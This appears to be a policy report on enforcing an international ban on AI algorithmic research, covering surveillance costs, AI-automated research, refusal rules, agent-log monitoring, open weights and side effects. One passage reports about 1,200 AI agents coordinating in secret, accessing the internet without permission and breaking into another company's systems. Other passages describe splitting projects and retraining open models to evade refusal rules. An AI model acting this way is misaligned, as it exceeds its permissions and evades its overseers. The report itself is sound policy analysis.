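To slow progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, research effort has to fall to 37% of its old level if $\lambda$ is 1, to 14% if it is 0.5, and to 4% if it is 0.3. The reduction Scher guesses would be more than enough in the first two cases. In the third, it would leave progress between 1.3× and 1.7× a year. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for AI research under a ban, but slowing progress to 1.5× looks achievable if Scher's guess is roughly right and AI systems do not take over the work of the people who stop.

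The ban's benefit might take time to appear, because companies already have unpublished methods that would keep leaking to hidden clusters after the research stopped. A state programme could also hire the best of the researchers who carried on despite the ban and direct them towards methods for small clusters. The ban would therefore slow the average violator more than the violators who matter most.

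### The cost of surveillance

Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of key researchers, which could cover their locations as well as their employers, as technologically ready because it faces no technical obstacles. They rate surveillance of researchers' computers and activities one step lower because it would take significant effort to implement. These ratings measure only feasibility. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that measures for halting AI would significantly expand international governmental authority over its development.

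Some of the measures would be hard to reconcile with ordinary academic life. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, secure offices where phones are banned, sting operations and lie detectors. He notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of 70,000 researchers, each round of testing would put 3,500 innocent people under suspicion.

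He also warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Records of whom researchers talk to and what they write would also help a government steal from a rival's companies. IFP, a US think tank that recommends preparing for risks from automated AI research, says that no policy should create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A permanent register of researchers would be hard to defend by that standard.

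AI Frontiers replies that inspections inside companies would change little because states can already steal most of the companies' secrets. That may be true of trade secrets, but it doesn't address the concern of researchers who don't want two governments reading their messages.

The less intrusive measures would slow research most. Cutting off funding, jobs and publication works on the large majority who would obey the law anyway, without surveillance of individuals. Auditors in a few dozen companies would cover the organisations behind most past innovations, and the approved list would keep new methods out of the largest legal runs. Extending interviews and monitoring to everyone at an AI conference would mean watching 14 times as many people as at the top companies, mainly to catch those who could do least with a discovery. A government that wanted most of the delay at a tolerable cost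 would not extend interviews and monitoring this far, and would spend the money on finding hidden chips and protecting whistleblowers.

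## Limiting the use of AI systems to do algorithmic research

Interviews, audits and funding rules restrict research by people, but AI models can also look for better algorithms, and a cap on training does not stop existing models from doing so. Once those models can do most of a researcher's job, a ban on research by humans leaves most of the available research labour unrestricted.

That labour could be enormous, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and models produce about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on test research tasks lasting up to eight hours:

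$$\frac{10^{13} \text{ tokens a day}}{5 \times 10^{5} \text{ tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ researchers}$$

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower than this estimate, which assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Even the low end, two million, is 400 times the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

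OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof shows that AI can find new algorithms, but the algorithm it produced is useless at the sizes AI training needs. The laboratories' everyday work is better evidence of how AI contributes to research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

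One of Anthropic's tests is a small-scale version of efficiency research. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code leaves to improve, so the result does not imply a 52× gain in real training.

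In a more open-ended project, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not fully carry over to full-sized models.

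Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a wrong step, and its best model suggested a better one in 64% of them. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the choice of benchmarks, and drops to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

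Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. It wrote in a US securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment.

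Google's account is more mixed. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had taken over some parts of the work. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the approach he described includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is a much looser meaning of the term than a system building its successor alone.

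AI can also write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. If programming took half of researchers' time and AI made it ten times faster, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would at most double the pace. Anthropic has run into this limit, as human code review has become a bottleneck.

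### The assumption behind the 2025 draft

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, which Barnett says are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also applies that term to any model that could substantially help develop a directly harmful one, so the draft works only if existing models contribute little to AI research.

The assumption that models contribute little to AI research was already becoming doubtful soon after MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and it no longer holds. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. By August, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.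 People still direct most of the work, so a ban on human research would slow it.

AI systems could offset much of a ban's effect on research. Scher guessed that a ban would leave 1–10% of the earlier research effort. If 10% remained and AI gave those researchers the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff estimated, the effective effort would be 40% of its earlier level. Assuming that progress is proportional to effort, effort would have to fall to 37% to slow progress from 3× to 1.5× a year. A tenfold gain would restore the remaining 10% to the full earlier level. However, people working in secret might not have access to the best models, so their gain could be smaller.

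### Telling research from ordinary programming

Any rule about what AI systems may do has to separate algorithmic research from the programming that millions of people use them for. Anthropic's speed test shows why this is hard. Someone could remove the names that identify the test's program as AI training code, then ask a model to make it faster without changing the results. A company that wanted faster weather forecasts would make much the same request.

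Field, Douglas and Krueger heard similar doubts when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" for it. One pointed out that even software that makes other programs run faster could count as self-improvement. Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it matches the danger people have in mind. The sample was small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but any drafter would have to answer these objections.

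An inspector can learn more from the context of a request to an AI system than from its wording. For example, a company that asks for a faster program, tests it on a language model and then starts a larger training run is probably doing algorithmic research. The inspector would need records of what happened on the chips, as well as the conversation with the AI system, to see that pattern.

### Refusal rules and monitoring by providers

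The easiest control to introduce would be a rule that AI models refuse to help with this research. Developers already publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Governments could require developers to add a rule against helping to make general-purpose AI cheaper to train, and to train their models to follow it.

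Requiring AI models to refuse to help with algorithmic research would stop careless users and some honest ones. A determined user could split a project into harmless-looking pieces, and a model that sees only one piece cannot recognise the project it belongs to. A rule strict enough to stop most of the research would also block students and ordinary programmers. Models also sometimes disobey instructions.

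Companies that provide models over the internet are better placed to notice a divided project, because they can compare a customer's requests over weeks. They could suspend the account or report it, much as banks report suspicious payments. A customer could respond by spreading the work across several providers. To detect this, the providers would have to share information about their customers, which would raise privacy problems.

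The bigger weakness is that the most important users are the providers themselves. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced research abilities for internal use. A company could make its public model refuse to do algorithmic research while using a version without that rule in its own laboratory. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but outsiders could verify this only if they could see how companies use AI internally.

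Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for people but is feasible for AI agents, which leave extensive logs. Reading an agent's logs doesn't invade anyone's privacy the way reading a scientist's messages does. Auditors' monitoring could therefore become less intrusive as AI takes over more of the research inside inspected companies.

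Auditors would need AI systems to search the logs, because there would be far too many for people to read. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs were accidents, whereas a company hiding research would try to make it hard to find.

Agents might also do research that nobody asked for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls for tools that detect when a company's own agents misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. This worry was mostly hypothetical in 2025. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take security tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not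 looking for better training methods, but if they had been, a rule that applied only to people would not have stopped them.

### Limits on research compute and approved models

An authority could avoid judging individual requests by limiting how much compute a laboratory uses for automated research. Three of the 14 measures of automation that Chan and colleagues propose would be useful for this: the distribution of compute among activities, compute's share of all research spending, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance. Companies could report some of these now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already tracks how much the company's staff use agents, how that use compares with labour costs, and how many experiments they run.

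A limit on the compute used to run AI researchers would have to be extremely tight. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI could run 5,000 expert-level AI researchers on 0.025% of the compute it uses to run models. A company could easily hide that much, and Chan and colleagues say developers still have to build systems for classifying compute use.

A limit on experiments would work better. Testing a new method means training models, which takes more compute than answering customers' questions and looks different from it. AI systems that couldn't run experiments could still produce theory and faster code, but they would have trouble finding out which of their ideas work.

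*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that authorities and data centre operators also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. It warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Rules that applied automatically to all companies above a certain size would reduce that risk but make it harder to respond to a danger at one company.

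Under an approved-model list, chips in monitored data centres would run only models that the authority had judged safe. Inspectors would check which model was running, so they would not have to decide whether a request was for research. They could record a sample of inputs and outputs, run the same inputs through the approved model on their own hardware, and investigate any outputs that did not match.

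Deciding which models to approve would be difficult. In late 2026, the models that customers most want for programming are also the ones that do the most AI research. Approving them would leave the gap open, but rejecting them would deprive customers of their best models and make companies fight the agreement much harder. Barnett also says that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to drive dangerous AI development by itself. The list would be most useful if the agreement took effect before such a model existed, because the cap on training would then keep new candidates from appearing.

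### Why open weights escape most controls

When a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model. Rules requiring it to refuse algorithmic research then have little effect, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. There is also no provider to monitor its use and no company budget to audit. A list of approved models would restrict its use only on monitored chips.

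MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a cluster of that size has 1.28 terabytes of memory. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so the cluster could hold one. A lower chip limit would help a little, but people can fit a model on fewer chips by storing each parameter with fewer digits.

If the cluster generated 5,000 tokens a second across many parallel tasks, it would produce about 430 million a day. At the same rate of tokens per researcher-day, that would match the output of about 860 researchers. This figure is illustrative and assumes an open model as good as a human expert. With such a model, a violator who would achieve little alone could do the work of a sizeable research group from one room.

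Governments can forbid new releases of open models, and a training cap would limit how capable later ones could become, but governments cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The capability of the best open model on the day the agreement starts therefore matters most. A May 2026 estimate put open models four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap has not changed, open models in December are about as capable as the best closed models were in August, when Anthropic's systems were already doing a quarter of its research with little supervision. Each month of delay before an agreement gives a secret project more capable open models to use, whatever the agreement then prohibits.

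### What a feedback loop would do to the cap

AI systems that improve algorithms can also improve themselves. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they find further improvements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* models this with an equation like the one for experimental compute, but with research labour as the input:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

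$A$ is software quality and $E$ is now research labour. As before, $\lambda$ is how much extra input helps and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises over time if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging their results gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of $A$ takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half.

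Applied to the running example, in which a dangerous system takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today, the model gives these waiting times from the day AI takes over all the research:

| Returns to research ($r$) | A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough after | A 16-chip cluster is enough after | A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, progress speeds up | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
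| 1, progress stays steady | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5 years |
| 0.8, progress slows down | 3.8 years | 6.2 years | 13 years |

Lowering the cap a hundredfold doubles how long it remains effective if algorithmic progress is steady, but adds less than three months if there is a strong feedback loop. With such a loop, a low cap would no longer be a substitute for stopping the research. The authority would also have only about six weeks between the legal limit failing and a hidden cluster becoming sufficient.

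The first row is far from certain. The model leaves out shortages of compute and data, and it predicts infinite progress after about 19 months, which is impossible. For two of the three research areas, the 90% intervals for $r$ extend below 1. Scale-dependent gains may also have inflated the estimates, so $r$ would probably be lower under a fixed cap. Training runs can take three months or more, which would also slow the loop.

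Limited compute could slow AI-driven algorithmic research more than any other factor. Researchers named compute as a limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. If methods have to be tested in experiments close to the size of the largest legal run, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. However, Anthropic's compute was not capped.

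Compute for small experiments is much less scarce. A hidden 16-chip cluster that spent half of each day running AI researchers and the other half testing their ideas could complete about 2,500 projects a year, each using as much compute as the experiments behind the original transformer. A compute shortage would therefore hold back methods whose benefits appear only in large runs far more than methods that suit a hidden cluster.

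## Side effects of restricting efficiency research

Efficiency research makes existing AI cheaper to run, saves electricity and lets people with few chips do more. Most of it, whether done by people or AI systems, is unrelated to getting round a compute cap. A restriction would give up some of these benefits, and it could push researchers into countries and fields that are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would reduce these effects by keeping the restriction narrow, exempting applications and paying researchers to do other work. The effects on cost and energy have been measured well, and stem-cell research offers a precedent for researchers migrating, but the other effects are largely conjecture.

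### Cost and electricity

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which competing companies sell close to cost, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The cost still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it compared prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question.

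Suppose a task costs $100 today. If the price falls fivefold each year, the task will cost $4 in two years. Without the threefold annual saving from algorithms, it would cost about $36.

Energy use per answer has fallen even faster. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. Better models account for a factor of 23 of that reduction. These are Google's own figures, and they leave out training. The median also doesn't reflect the few prompts that use far more energy.

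But total electricity use has kept rising. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It still projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, because more people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks. A research ban would therefore mainly reduce the useful work people get from each chip, since total electricity use depends more on how many chips are running. MIRI's draft would also forbid the design of more efficient AI chips, which would remove another way to save energy.

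The training cap would cause part of this loss even without a research ban. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the threefold yearly saving to distillation from steadily improving large models. If that is right, much of the saving would end once developers could no longer train better large models.

### Can inference be exempt?

A law would have difficulty restricting research that makes training more efficient while leaving research on inference free, because training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts the model. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generating these attempts takes 75–80% of post-training time.

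Speculative decoding shows how a method can move from one use to the other. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. The answers are as good as before. Google uses this method to serve more people with fewer chips. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes using it in training, where it made generation about twice as fast and the whole reinforcement learning process 1.7 times as fast. This is close to what Amdahl's law predicts if generation takes 80% of the time:

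$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/2} \approx 1.67$$

Like FlashAttention, the method saves time but not FLOP, so it would help a hidden cluster more than a legal run. The cluster could do 1.7 times as much reinforcement learning in a year, which is equivalent to about six months of progress at the historical rate.

The method needs adapting for training. *Fast LLM Post-training* found that the ordinary version can speed up generation during training by as little as 10%. A law could therefore allow work on serving finished models but restrict work on adapting the method for training. That distinction would be weak, because a skilled engineer or an AI system might do the adaptation quickly, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) has already added the method to an open-source training framework.

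Research on number formats is even harder to separate by purpose. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) uses formats that take only four bits per number and suit both training and inference. It aims to bring their benefits to Hopper chips such as the H100, which have no built-in support for them. Owners of small hidden clusters would also benefit.

A partial exemption still makes sense. Governments could allow research on cooling, on keeping fewer machines idle and on distilling approved models into smaller ones. They could also let companies keep using any method that is already public, since a ban would not stop anyone with a hidden cluster from using it. New decoding methods and number formats would need individual review, partly because faster inference also lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research. The notes to MIRI's draft include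 inference algorithms among the research to restrict, so its drafters would have to narrow the scope to allow even a partial exemption.

### Universities, small companies and poorer countries

Among those who train models, a ban on efficiency research might hurt a small laboratory less than it would have hurt a large company that could keep expanding. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their study of training that past algorithmic progress benefited developers with more compute more than smaller ones, because the largest gains appeared only in big runs. This runs against the expectation that people with little money or few chips would lose the most from a ban.

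For people who only use models, the loss is clearer. The price study by Gundlach and colleagues finds that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices in November 2025, and that the cost of running the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A university in a poor country may be unable to afford the best model when it comes out, but it can wait for that level of performance to become cheap. A research ban would make the wait longer. But under a training cap, the best models would stop growing larger and more expensive, so the gap between rich and poor users might stop widening. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

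The exemption for applications in MIRI's draft agreement would help a clinic that wanted a better diagnostic tool, but not a university group that studies how to train general-purpose models with less compute, because the agreement is meant to stop that research. The group could still train small models with known methods on up to 16 H100s.

### Safety research

The basic case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) is that making each new level of capability safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety work. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. A research ban could provide this time, but it could also make safety researchers less productive.

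Suppose a ban extends the time before someone can build a dangerous system from $t_0$ to $t_1$ years, and cuts the yearly output of safety research to a share $q$ of its old level. The total amount of safety research increases if

$$q\,t_1 > t_0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{t_0}{t_1}$$

In the earlier example, a ban that slows progress from 3× to 1.5× a year makes the cap last 2.7 times as long. Safety research would then produce more in total over the life of the cap than it would without the ban, as long as it kept more than 37% of its yearly output.

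In this calculation, a year of work on today's models is worth as much as a year of work on later, more capable ones. If the hardest safety problems appear only in more capable models, some of the extra years would be worth less. However, the training cap would cause that loss, because it prevents those models from being built.

The research ban could also harm safety research. Safety researchers would need approval to test new training methods and would have to do without new tools that make experiments cheaper. Some would lose their jobs if AI companies shrank, although people who had worked on capabilities could move into safety research. Any estimate of the size of these effects would be a guess.

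Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could do the necessary safety research during a short pause, because early systems might not solve the problems quickly enough or might be untrustworthy. This is a reason to want more time, but it does not justify obstructing safety experiments in the meantime. Carlsmith points out that an agreement that only halts progress is easier to design than one that also allows safety research and includes a process for approving further steps. A workable ban would need the harder design, with a quick way to approve safety experiments in monitored data centres.

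### Where researchers might go

The best evidence on displacement comes from research on human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001, the US government stopped federal funding for work on cells extracted from embryos after that date, and kept the rule until 2009. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared papers in this field with papers on other stem cells, which the rule did not affect. It credited papers with authors from several countries to each of those countries.

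| Location of authors | Share of embryonic stem-cell papers, 1999–2010 | Share of other stem-cell papers, 1999–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% |
| Countries with permissive policies | 54% | 43% |

The US funding rule had no significant effect on the country's total output. Some states replaced the federal money, and researchers worked more with colleagues in permissive countries. Countries with restrictive policies, most of which banned the research, did much less of it than expected from their work on other stem cells. Legal bans therefore seem to have reduced research at home while other countries took a larger share.

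These figures are counts of papers and don't show how many scientists moved. Levine surveyed scientists for *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* and found that stem cell scientists were relatively mobile, particularly in states with restrictive policies. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China, despite its permissive policies, appealed mainly to US scientists of Chinese origin.

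A restriction can also encourage other governments to invest in the restricted research. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people saw American reluctance about stem-cell research as an opportunity for their own countries. A government outside an AI agreement might reason the same way. It would have trouble buying chips for large training runs, but efficiency research needs few chips. An agreement that included both the United States and China would leave researchers with fewer attractive places to go than the American stem-cell rule did.

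Paying researchers to do other work should keep most of them from moving abroad. If governments paid 5,000 people $1 million a year each, it would cost $5 billion a year, just over 1% of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But Overcast shows that governments compete for experts whose old work has ended, and may want them for weapons programmes.

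Secret military work is a risk inside member countries too. MIRI's draft would let sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, give inspectors less physical access. Researchers who moved there would be harder to monitor than those in companies. Nobody knows how many would move, but a few dozen capable people could matter.

Other researchers might switch to approaches outside deep learning, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. If a ban pushed talented researchers toward these approaches, their work could weaken the cap more than the banned research would have. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to pay researchers to work on particular applications, and not just to stop their previous work.

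### Who keeps the lead

Under a ban, leading companies would keep the methods they already have. Their competitors would lose the chance to develop equally good ones, and the best existing models would face no new rivals. The leaders might then raise their prices, although existing open models would limit how much. The training cap would also reduce the value of the leaders' methods, since they could not use them in larger training runs.

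The stem-cell case gives some evidence that restrictions favour institutions that are already strong. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that researchers at elite American institutions, and those with foreign partners, drove US work in the field after 2003. These researchers had more ways to replace the resources that the rule restricted.

Carlsmith's larger worry is that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but even if they are right, drafters would still have to decide who may use the best permitted methods. If the authority published the approved methods with full instructions, smaller companies could catch up, but so could anyone with a hidden cluster. If each company kept its methods to itself, the leaders would stay ahead. As a compromise,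 the authority could require companies to share only methods that work mainly in large, monitored runs.

### Other sciences

Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Their exemption would protect specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But it would leave many scientists without further improvements to the general-purpose models they use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. These figures measure reported use, not how much AI helped.

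The rules on chips could also hold back phones and ordinary computers, because MIRI's draft restricts advances in manufacturing AI chips, and these products depend on the same processes. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring of chip production to have little effect on other products, because inspectors can recognise AI chips by features such as their large, fast memory. This reasoning is sound for finished chips.

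Inspectors could protect some scientific computing by limiting the number formats a chip can use. Many physics simulations need 64 bits per number, while AI training usually needs 16 or fewer, so a physicist could keep a large cluster that was poorly suited to training AI. This would not help weather forecasters who have switched to AI models. Shared software would remain a problem, since a compiler that makes a climate simulation run faster on AI chips may also speed up a language model.
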